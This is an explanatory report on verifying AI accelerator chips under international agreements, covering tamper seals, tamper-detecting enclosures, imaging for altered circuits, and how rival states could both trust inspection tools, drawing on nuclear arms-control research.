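Some seals rely on a random surface. An inspector brushes on clear resin containing reflective flakes and photographs it under light from several directions. On the next visit, the inspector repeats the photographs and compares the two sets. It is hard to reproduce the angles of thousands of flakes, so a copy should look different. Sandia National Laboratories, in the United States, developed a tag of this kind for arms control. Inspectors could also photograph the natural texture of the board or solder at high magnification,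 without adding anything to the module. Each method takes minutes and leaves the chip unharmed, but accelerators run hot, and someone would have to test whether years of heating and cooling change the pattern.

Seals, like fingerprints, provide evidence only about the period since inspectors applied or recorded them. A seal is also useful only if the host cannot remove and restore it undetected. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argues that a host would struggle to do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators without being detected. This argument is reasonable if defeating each seal takes skilled work and sometimes fails. It is less reassuring if the host develops a reliable technique, because defeating more seals would then take more work but add little risk of detection.

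The objection is stronger when the adversary is a state. No published test shows that any seal would withstand an attack by a state's laboratories, and a state can buy the same servers and practise in secret until its technique works. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says that full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if ever. It therefore treats seals as a supplement to guards and cameras.

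Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than use the host's, and would point them at the chips to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying one. They also propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building, and estimate that setting this up would take less than two years. Baker would extend video surveillance to chips in transit and begin inspecting them for tampering soon after production. A host that wanted to open a sealed tray would then also have to deceive the cameras.

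### Enclosures that detect an intrusion

An enclosure can do more than a seal by measuring its own condition. The designer has to choose how much to enclose, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers everything from a single chip to several racks. A small enclosure leaves less room for hidden changes and technicians have to open it less often, but it is harder to cool when it holds a powerful accelerator.

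In one design, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the enclosure's walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which vary from one enclosure to the next, and turns them into a secret key. Drilling or cutting changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. An inspector could send the enclosure a nonce to sign with the key, and a correct signature would show that the mesh was still intact. According to O'Gara and colleagues, such an enclosure protects its contents without a battery. But producing the key may take seconds, so the device also needs continuous monitoring to stop a fast attack.

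Similarly ambitious enclosures already protect small security processors. Four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM device. How well they would resist an attack by a state is unclear, partly because their makers publish little about how the protection works.

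In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested a way to detect tampering inside an ordinary server. They placed two antennas inside the metal case and measured how well radio signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travelled from one to the other. The signals bounce off everything inside, so moving a cable or inserting an object changes the signal strength at some frequencies. The system records the pattern while the case is intact and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

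The researchers used a robot to push a needle one millimetre thick 40 millimetres into a running Dell server, through holes they had drilled in the lid. They repeated this at 117 positions over ten days while the processor's load rose and fell. Fans and temperature changes also affect the radio signals, so the researchers had first taken 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They set the alarm threshold so that no legitimate measurement would trigger it. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, depending on the time, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than five dollars each.

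These are good results for such a small intrusion. Replacing a module requires opening the case, which disturbs the signals much more than a needle does. But the results exclude 53 of the 170 positions the needle could reach in the server, nearly all in regions that the signals barely covered. The system is also weak near the walls of the case, including the underside of the main board. More antennas might help.

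The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms. The researchers chose the threshold using measurements from one server over ten days. A site with ten thousand accelerators, eight to a server, would produce about 456,000 server-days in a year, and some of those days would include faults and temperatures that the test did not cover. The Dell server also had no accelerators or liquid cooling. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment with a modern AI server before inspectors could rely on the method.

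Staat and colleagues did not test an adversary who adapts to the system. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues argue that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the inside of the case and then send false signals to the receiver. They counter this with a small panel of 64 reflectors that the system can switch individually. When the system changes the settings unpredictably, the correct pattern changes too, so the attacker doesn't know which signals to imitate.

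The panel also makes it more practical to use a narrow range of frequencies, which avoids interference with other radio services. In a desktop computer, the basic system detected a thinner needle at all 250 positions with the full range, but missed it at 77 percent of them with a narrow one. With the panel on random settings, it missed between 36 and 70 percent at the same frequency. Choosing the settings deliberately improved detection further. Inspectors should still use the full range if they can get permission.

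### Looking inside without opening the package

A laboratory can produce much sharper X-ray images than portable equipment can, and can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. These show the solder, the wiring inside the package and the metal connections that run through the memory stacks, so a dummy package with no working parts would be obvious.

X-rays might also expose an H200 declared as an H100, which speed and memory tests cannot do reliably. The 80-gigabyte H100 uses five memory stacks, and the H200 apparently uses six. If the unused position in the H100 holds only blank silicon, an X-ray would show that it has no connections. The test would fail if the maker sometimes leaves a real but disabled stack there, so the inspecting side would have to X-ray several reference samples first. X-rays would probably not expose an H200 declared as an H20, because both appear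 to use six stacks.

Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into the package, usually through water, and records the echoes. Sound reflects strongly from even a very thin layer of air, so the image shows where layers have separated. Careless heating can cause this separation, as can opening and reclosing a package. The image can therefore help inspectors find signs that someone has tried to reach the device key. Acoustic microscopy doesn't show the circuits, and the many layers in a modern package make the echoes hard to interpret.

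Silicon is transparent to some infrared wavelengths, and accelerator dies usually sit face down, so an inspector can image the circuits through the back of the die with an infrared microscope. The microscope can resolve details of roughly half a micrometre. Neighbouring transistors in an H100 are about a tenth of that distance apart, so the image shows large blocks, such as the computing units and caches, but not individual circuits. This would be enough to recognise an older die with a false marking, but not to find a small alteration.

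X-ray images can show much finer detail, but so far only with the intense beams of a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). Most laboratories have to destroy a chip to examine its individual circuits.

### Finding altered circuits

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023, reports the best public test of how well a laboratory can find altered circuits. It covers four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The digital part of a die consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps. A saboteur could alter a chip during production by putting a working cell where the design has a filler, or by replacing one working cell with another.

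Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which researchers changed chips' design files because they couldn't alter the finished chips. A "red team" made ten changes to each design, and a "blue team" that hadn't been told what they were had to find where the design and the chip disagreed. The laboratory milled away material from the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon with a chemical, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each cell in the pictures with the design.

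| Generation | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also had most of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate on that chip was still low, at about one in 4,100 cells, and people can check a few hundred suspicious cells by hand. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, and a cleaner laboratory would have reduced that number.

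Current accelerators are much harder to examine than the chips in the experiment, which were tiny. TSMC makes the H100 with a process from its 5-nanometre family, several generations after 28 nanometres and with a different transistor design. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the H100's 814 square millimetres, and the chip's smaller features would require sharper, slower images. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, each billion cells would produce around 245,000 false alarms. Several faster microscopes could reduce the time, and a laboratory could image only important areas, such as the security processor that holds the device key, if the maker disclosed where they were.

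The experiment also concerns a particular kind of cheating, in which the host changes the cells in a die. Specialists can cut or join a few connections on a finished chip, but replacing or rearranging cells requires control over the design or the factory. This kind of cheating is a remote possibility for a host with foreign-made chips. It is more realistic where the host state also controls a chip maker, and inspectors may need this kind of examination most in that case.

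### Changes that an image does not show

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better images and software would reduce the misses. Dorschel and colleagues tested this using the same images. They located the small metal connections in each cell, averaged them over up to 50 copies to remove noise, and used the resulting pattern to identify the cell. Their method found all 40 changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It gave more on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright spots in the images looked like connections.

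They also found that every generation included cells that do different things but look almost the same from the back, a problem that sharper pictures of the same kind would not solve. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of connections. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had only near matches. The red team happened not to use the identical pairs, but if it had, the improved method would probably have missed those changes too.

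To show that this matters, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which swapping two or three look-alike cells disabled a basic security check. Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the look-alike cells. Doing so for the five identical pairs made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013 percent larger. An agreement could require this of future chips, but that would not help with chips already in data centers. The researchers expect look-alikes to be more common in newer generations. This is plausible, but the prediction is based on four sets of cells, none newer than 28 nanometres.

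A factory can alter a chip without changing the shape of its circuits. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by adding traces of other elements, which is called doping. Changing the doping in a few places could change what a circuit does, yet ordinary electron microscope images might look normal. Dorschel and colleagues note that special techniques can make differences in doping visible, but expect them to be costly and difficult to apply evenly across an entire die. Clean images therefore support a finding that nobody has altered the layout, but not the broader finding that nobody has altered the chip.

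Images are poor evidence of how many of a chip's units are enabled. On a GH100 die, the disabled units look much like the others. The fuses that disable them are tiny, the maker may be the only one who knows where they are, and some types leave no visible mark. A thermal camera might show which units are working while the chip runs. But units that firmware has switched off temporarily would also stay cool, so the camera could not show that a unit is permanently disabled.

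### Where the reference sample comes from

Puschner and colleagues had the design files for their chips, but NVIDIA is unlikely to give its designs to foreign inspectors. Inspectors would usually compare a suspect chip with a reference sample instead. This comparison would miss any alteration present in both.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. In a procedure from American national laboratories, they compare a warhead with a "golden copy", another warhead they already accept as genuine. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), confidence in the golden copy comes from how they obtained it. A warhead inspectors pick at random from missiles ready for launch would be a good candidate, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

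Reference samples of popular accelerators are easier to get. The inspecting side can buy H100s from several sellers in different countries without saying what they are for. A host would find it hard to tamper with all of them, although the maker could still have put the same alteration in every chip. For chips that are not on general sale, such as many of Google's TPUs, the inspecting side may have to choose samples at random from the host's racks. Comparing chips from several sites would expose an alteration unless the host had made it to all of them.

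### What teardowns of Huawei's chips settled

Laboratories have already identified the origin of an accelerator's silicon when the paperwork indicated a different one. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 it became public that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. TSMC reported the matter to the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, and Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the rules took effect.

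TechInsights later examined samples of the newer Ascend 910C and again found dies from TSMC, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Identifying a chip's manufacturer is much easier than finding an altered cell, because each manufacturer's process leaves characteristic dimensions, materials and structures all over the die. An analyst can therefore recognise the process from a small area, without the complete design.

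The teardowns are strong evidence of who made those dies, but they don't show how the dies reached Huawei or how many other Ascend chips contain them. Unlike TechInsights, an inspector may need the host's permission to take chips apart.

### Getting a chip out of the building

A host may refuse to hand over a chip even if it has nothing to hide. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but other parts of the module can keep firmware, logs and the device key. The host may also worry that a foreign laboratory will learn something about its work or find a weakness in chips the host still uses. Protecting the maker's design is another reason to refuse, but it is a weak one for an H100, which a foreign laboratory could buy.

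The two sides could examine the chips together in a laboratory on the host's territory, with staff from both watching each step. They could also agree to let the host remove or erase the board's storage chips first, but the inspecting side would then lose any evidence of altered firmware. A host might prefer to offer chips that have already failed, since it loses little by giving them up. Inspectors can use failed chips to learn what a chip model normally looks like, but these chips are poor evidence about the rest of the site because the host decides which chips to call failures.

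The agreement should let inspectors choose the chips, limit how many they may take each year, and provide for compensation when a test destroys one. It should also state which secrets justify refusing a test and which other test the host must then accept. Otherwise the host could use confidentiality to withhold the chips that would fail.

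## Inspection tools that one side supplies

Almost every check beyond reading a label needs equipment, and one side has to supply it. Attestation, for example, needs a computer that sends the nonce and checks the signature. If the host lends the inspector a laptop, the inspector has to trust a screen the host controls, just as with an unsigned readout. If the inspector brings the laptop, the host has to let a rival's computer exchange data with some of its most valuable machines.

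The simplest case to consider is a handheld tool. The inspector plugs it into an isolated tray, waits a minute or two, and reads "genuine" or "not genuine" for each accelerator. The tool would need four things:

- *Test code*, which sends challenges, runs short calculations on the chip and decides the result.
- *Reference data*, such as the maker's public keys, the approved firmware measurements, the speeds of reference samples and any fingerprints from enrolment.
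- *A processor and memory* to run the code, with a clock and a source of random numbers.
- *A connector and a display*.

Such a tool appears to be only an idea so far, although most of its parts exist. NVIDIA has a program that verifies its chips' signed reports, and Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program runs on ordinary H200s. It would be much harder to make a tool that two rival states would both accept. People in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem the longest. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) describes research on trusting treaty equipment as continuous over the previous 30 years.

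### What each side fears

In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visited the United States to confirm that some nuclear weapon components were real. Because the components were secret, the Americans showed the inspectors only the green light on a radiation detector. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton professor Alexander Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

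A host that supplies the tool for inspecting chips could rig it to pass fakes. A crudely rigged tool would show "genuine" for every chip, and the inspector could expose it by connecting a known fake. A more sophisticated one would work correctly until it received a hidden signal, then pass any chip. Nuclear specialists call this feature a hidden switch.

Hidden switches are a greater danger in a chip-inspection tool than in a radiation detector. A detector only receives radiation from the object, but a chip-inspection tool exchanges data with the chip, so a fake chip could send the signal that activates the switch. Shielding the tool from radio signals would not prevent this.

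The host has different fears about a tool that the inspector supplies. The tool could copy AI models, logs or passwords from the tray. It could also change the chip's firmware and leave a weakness for the inspecting state to use later. Even a tool with no hidden functions reveals which known flaws the host has not yet fixed, because it lists firmware versions.

Sharing an inspection tool's results is easier for chips than for nuclear warheads. A warhead's radiation reveals its design, so the measurement itself is secret. A chip tool mostly measures what the maker has published or the host has declared, such as the model, the unit's identifier and the speed. Both sides can therefore see most of the results, as long as the tool cannot access anything else in the tray.

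### Tool authentication and tool certification

Arms-control specialists use separate terms for the assurance each side needs. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Authentication is the process by which the inspecting side gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data. Authenticating a tool is separate from authenticating a chip, since an authenticated tool may find that a chip is fake.

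Marleau (2015), in the Beijing presentation *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, stresses that both ideas apply to the whole system, not only the hardware. Even a tool that reports accurately gives a useless result if its cable is connected to the wrong tray.

Assuring either the inspecting side or the host that a tool can be trusted is fairly easy, but assuring both is hard. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains the difficulty with the question "Who gets it last?" Suppose the inspecting side takes the tool to its own laboratory, checks every part and puts it back together. The inspecting side is now satisfied, but the host is not, because a rival has had the tool to itself and could have added something. If the host then takes the tool away to examine it, the inspecting side has the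 same doubt, and another round of checks would only repeat the problem.

Brotz argues that a tool counts as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, so even an ordinary laptop from a shop is a host-supplied tool if the host bought and prepared it before the visit.

The two sides also have different standards. MacArthur and colleagues say the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspecting side requires "appropriate" confidence in authentication. This makes some sense because a host cannot take back a leaked secret, but an inspector who misses a fake chip may find another one later. Still, either side can veto a design, so the inspecting side's lower standard does not make its demands easier to ignore.

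### When the chip's maker is on one side

A host that has examined every part of the tool may still worry about the chip. The chip's maker could have built in an undisclosed function that an ordinary-looking message from the tool might activate. This concern is most serious when the maker is in the inspecting side's country.

China has publicly raised the possibility of hidden functions in NVIDIA's chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips,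 and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

NVIDIA denied the allegation the same evening. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also argued that chips should not have such functions. This argument was partly a reply to people in the United States who wanted to make these functions compulsory.

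Neither statement is strong evidence. The regulator reportedly relied on what Americans had said, not on tests of the H20, and NVIDIA had an obvious commercial reason to deny the claim. NVIDIA would also find it very hard to prove its denial. A review of nuclear verification equipment, quoted in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, concluded that no accepted method can show that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

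A host might refuse an American tool on these grounds, which matters more for an inspection agreement than who was right. Limiting what the tool can send to the chip would help, but examining the tool would not answer the objection. A Chinese inspector in an American data center has the opposite worry, that the maker has designed its chips to detect an inspection and return false answers. An American company also holds the master key behind the chips' signatures, so this inspector would want a tool that relies on more than signatures.

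### What nuclear arms control built

In nuclear inspections, the usual answer to the host's fears is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that processes secret measurements but shows the inspector only whether an item passed. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes how one would work. In an open mode, the inspector tests harmless radioactive sources and sees the detailed data. In a secure mode, the system measures the secret item and shows only a red or green light. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit shuts it down and erases the data. The enclosure has to block outgoing signals that could leak secrets and incoming signals that could carry commands.

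Designers have used attribute tests and template tests. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template test compares the item with a recording from an item that the inspecting side already accepts as genuine. A tool for inspecting chips could use either. Measuring a chip's speed and memory would be an attribute test, and comparing the chip with a reference sample would be a template test.

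Several groups built working prototypes. The table is based on the review in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019).

| System | Origin | Test | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | attributes | 16-bit processor with custom software |
| AMS/IB | American researchers, for talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | six attributes | five computers |
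| NG-AMS | successor to AMS/IB | attributes | a computer running Windows XP, with a simple 8-bit chip as the barrier |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories | template | two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure |
| UK–Norway | joint project from 2007 | attributes | modern 8-bit chip, with published designs and software |
| IBX | Princeton, 2015 | template | modern processor running Linux |

These systems show that engineers can build a barrier that gives a pass or fail result, but they did not solve the trust problem. Kütt and Glaser conclude that in 30 years nobody has demonstrated a system that a host would allow near secret items and whose results an inspector would trust. They were promoting a rival design, but they include their own earlier system in the criticism, noting that its processor and circuit board were proprietary, although much of its software was open. *Disarmament Hacking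 2.0* (2021) describes that system as a cheap platform for comparing ideas, not as equipment for real inspections.

Complexity was the main obstacle to authenticating these tools. Kouzes and Fuller warn that unnecessary functions are extremely expensive, because whoever authenticates a tool has to examine every function. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that people kept adding features until nobody fully understood the device.

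A chip tool could avoid some of these problems by showing the chip's identifier, public key and measured speed instead of a green light. The inspector could compare these with other evidence. The barrier would then have to protect only the rest of the tray.

The two sides also risk agreeing on a tool because it looks reassuring. Johnston and Warner (2020), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, use "security theater" for measures that appear to provide security but do little to stop a real adversary. They worked in a team at Argonne National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in security systems, and say they often found such measures, including in international nuclear safeguards. A pass/fail display is especially open to this criticism because it looks the same whether or not there is a sound test behind it.

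### Testing the tool on known chips

An obvious way to authenticate a tool is to try it on chips whose status the inspecting side already knows. Suppose the inspector brings ten, some genuine H100s and some relabelled parts, and tests them in random order without telling the host which is which. A tool that answers at random has a one in two chance of being right each time. The chance that it gets all ten right is

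(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

This test also catches a tool that passes everything, because some of the ten are fakes. But a tool with a hidden switch gives correct answers as long as nobody triggers the switch, no matter how many items are tested. Kouzes and Fuller likewise note that functional tests of nuclear equipment can find bad designs and broken parts but cannot reveal a hidden feature that acts only on a chosen signal.

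Keeping the test order secret still makes some kinds of cheating harder. If the inspector mixes known fakes with the declared chips on the day of the inspection, a host employee who triggers the switch at the wrong moment will make the tool pass a known fake. Secrecy does not help when the fake chip itself triggers the switch.

Randomly changing the tool's settings can trigger some tampering that would otherwise stay dormant. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, tried this with three radiation detectors. They gave one detector software that falsified its data on only one day of the week. The false data would let a host remove half of a radioactive source without the detector showing a loss. The researchers took 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, choosing the detector's clock time and two other settings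 at random, and compared the results with those from an unaltered detector on the same settings.

The researchers could see the false measurements by eye once they plotted the results against one of the settings, even when the two detectors came from different manufacturers and one was decades old. A simple alarm threshold did not work because ordinary differences between detectors were too large. With 100 random times spread over a week, the chance of missing the day on which the software acts is about one in five million. But the researchers knew that the tampering depended on the clock. Tampering triggered by something the inspector does not vary, or by a very rare value, would probably go undetected.

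The comparison would be easier for some functions of a chip tool, such as checking signatures. Two radiation detectors never give identical results, but two honest tools that check the same signature must agree exactly, so a single disagreement would justify an investigation. The rare switch would remain a problem.

### Choosing among identical tools

Testing cannot rule out a hidden switch, so somebody has to look inside the tool. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets the inspecting side do this without handling the copy it will use. Adapted to a chip tool, the procedure would work as follows.

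1. Both sides design the tool together, and each keeps a full copy of the design.
2. The host examines and certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspecting side chooses one copy at random for the inspection, and one or more others to take home.
4. Its laboratory dismantles the copies it took home and compares them with the design.
5. Both sides store the remaining copies under joint seals, as spares.
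6. The two sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The host is protected because the copies that leave the country have never touched its chips, and because the inspecting side is never alone with the working copy. Random selection protects the inspecting side, since the host cannot know which copies the laboratory will dismantle. Kouzes and Fuller call it perhaps the most powerful way to authenticate equipment.

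Suppose the two sides have ten copies of an inspection tool. The inspecting side dismantles five, then picks one of the other five at random and uses it. If the host has rigged one copy, that copy has a one in two chance of escaping dismantling and then a one in five chance of being picked, so the host has a 10 percent chance of success. If the host has rigged five, only one of the 252 ways to choose which five to dismantle avoids every rigged copy, so the host's chance of success is 1/252, or 0.4 percent.

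| Rigged copies, of ten | Dismantling reveals at least one | Inspector uses a rigged copy undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The host does best by rigging only one of the ten copies, which gives it a 10 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it tried this at five inspections, with ten new copies each time, it would have a 97 percent chance of being caught at least once. Dismantling more copies would increase the chance of catching the host, but it would not reduce the host's 10 percent chance of success, which is the chance of picking the one rigged tool out of ten. To reduce that, the two sides would need more copies.

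All these figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy reveals the rigging. If the laboratory cannot recognise the alteration, the host can rig all ten copies and succeed every time. Modern processors are very difficult to examine, as the experiments with electron microscopes showed.

The software needs the same scrutiny. Kouzes and Fuller propose that the inspecting side read the source code, build the program from it with the same tools, and confirm that the result is identical to the program installed in the device. Without this comparison, the inspecting side may have read a program that the device does not run. Brotz suggests a similar comparison at each stage of the design, starting from an agreed list of functions, to check that the tool does everything on the list and nothing else. This is much harder than comparing two copies of a file, because it requires deciding whether a circuit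 does only what a written requirement allows. Brotz says that many of the methods for this still need research or don't exist.

Custody is the other weak point, because the copies are no longer interchangeable once someone alters one. Joint seals let both sides see whether anyone has opened the store, and Kouzes and Fuller would add cameras. A repaired or updated tool must be authenticated again. For repairs, Kouzes and Fuller suggest choosing replacement parts at random from the sealed stock and sending another part of the same kind to the inspecting side's laboratory.

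MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can be "cumbersome and expensive" and that joint development had been only partly tested. They had in mind a third version of the American attribute system, but Kütt and Glaser report that nobody built a prototype. A handheld chip tool might be easier to manage because it could be cheap and small enough to keep dozens of copies in one safe. The two sides would still have to agree on the design and guard the safe.

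### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the tool's internals simple enough to check. They built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and its MOS 6502 processor, which dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and an H100 has about 19 million times as many.

They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. It has so little computing power that a hidden function would be extremely difficult to fit in, and it is implausible that its designers planted a weakness for use against treaty equipment that nobody had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit, so there is a public reference to compare it with.

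The system measures gamma radiation and sorts about 262,000 detected rays into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the count *M* in each range with the count *T* in the template, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

A small total means the item matches the template. The researchers tested the system on a cobalt source and on the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. Across 150 measurements of each, the totals clearly separated the two. A measurement in a real inspection would take two to three minutes. The data were about as detailed as those from a modern system. The designs are public and cost about $250 to build, according to Princeton Engineering.

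The experiment shows that an old processor can do this job, but not that two states would trust the result. The researchers used laboratory sources instead of warheads, and no state's specialists appear to have publicly tried to defeat the device. Parts such as the high-voltage supply and the circuit that digitises the detector's signal also need checking. A company still makes the 6502, so an inspector has to establish that a particular chip is old or unaltered. The tool therefore has its own chip authentication problem, although a far smaller one than the H100's. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to check the chip.

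The 6502 could do only a small part of a chip tool's work. It could probably check a signature, which involves arithmetic on numbers with a hundred digits or more, but this might take minutes or longer. It could not check the answer to a speed test, because the matrix multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations, and even the quick check with a random column takes about six billion, on matrices of two gigabytes each. It also could not operate the fast connection to an accelerator, so another computer would have to collect the chip's answers and pass them on.

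### Two devices instead of one

The goal of all these methods is one tool that both sides trust. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, thinks this is close to impossible for rival states. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a plan for monitoring what AI chips compute, Cankaya proposes that each side use its own device and that the two check each other.

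In the draft, the inspecting side's device sits in the host's data center and monitors network traffic. It sends only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the traffic but do not reveal its content. The host does not trust this device, so it receives a copy of everything the device sends and calculates the same hashes itself. If the hashes match, the device has sent only what it should.

The parts that both sides have to trust are simple. An optical splitter copies a signal by joining glass fibres so that light passes into both, and an inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. A data diode lets light travel in only one direction. Neither contains a processor or software in which someone could hide a switch.

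A dishonest device could still hide information in the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the host receives the message and resends it with its own laser, which removes any such pattern. The inspecting side needs to know whether the host has changed the message, so another splitter returns a copy to the device that sent it. The device can still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which raises an alarm. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

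The system's parts, such as splitters and devices that copy network traffic, are already in commercial use, but nobody appears to have built the complete system yet. In the draft, Cankaya lists the system's resistance to determined attack as one of the things that still need work.

### Could it work with a handheld tool?

Much of this approach would carry over to attestation. Each side would bring a small device, and an optical link would connect the isolated tray to both. The inspector's device sends a nonce, and a splitter lets the host confirm that nothing else went in. The chip returns a signed report, which a second splitter copies to both devices. Each device checks the signature against the maker's public key and displays the result.

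Checking a signature suits this arrangement unusually well. It needs no secret, so neither side has to hide anything in its device. This fits the recommendation by MacArthur and colleagues that treaty tools contain no secret keys. The result is also exact, so if the two devices disagree about a signature, one of them is wrong, and the two sides can repeat the calculation on any computer. The host can also relay messages with its own laser without causing suspicion, because any change to the nonce or the report would make the check fail.

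A host that suspects a backdoor might fear that the inspector's nonce, supposedly a random number, is really a command to the chip. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the nonce together. The host writes down a random number and seals it in an envelope, the inspector announces another, and they open the envelope and add the two numbers to get the nonce. Neither side can control the sum, because each fixed its own number before learning the other's. The inspector still knows that the nonce is fresh.

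The chip's answer raises a similar concern, because part of a signature can look random and a rigged chip could hide a few bytes there, perhaps enough for an encryption key. A cautious host might therefore insist that the report stay in the building. The inspector could not then check it again at home, so the agreement would have to specify whether the host's secrecy or the inspector's second check takes priority.

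The host's device could also relay the nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere, because it sits between the inspector and the tray. Inspectors would have to put the device inside the shielded enclosure with the tray and make sure it has no other connections.

Other checks are harder to divide between two devices.

| Check | Does each side's own device work? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a report | yes | the maker's public key has to be the right one |
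| Speed and memory size | mostly | the inspector's test program has to run on the host's chip |
| Physical fingerprint | partly | the inspector has to keep the stored records secret |

In a speed test, both sides can time the chip with their own clocks and check the answer on their own computers. But the test program runs inside the host's machine, where it might do more than multiply matrices, so the host would want to read the source code and build the program itself. The inspector would then want proof that the host had not changed it. If the chip is declared as strong, the host can write the program and the inspector need only check the answer and the time, since no program can make a slow chip fast. The inspector needs control of the program when the chip is declared as weak.

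Cankaya suggests a further safeguard for calculations too large for the inspector to perform on a simple device. The device gives the problem to a fast but untrusted computer without revealing the host's claimed answer, so the computer cannot simply repeat it. The device then compares the computer's answer with the host's.

Fingerprinting is the hardest method to reconcile with letting the host examine the inspector's device. The inspecting side has to store responses to seeds it has not used yet, and if the device held those responses, a host that read them would know what a substitute chip should answer. The inspector could instead bring only the seeds, record the chip's responses on site, and compare them with the stored fingerprints at home. The inspector would then leave without knowing whether the chip had passed, and would need seals or cameras to keep the chip in place until the result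 arrived.

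## Combining the checks in one inspection

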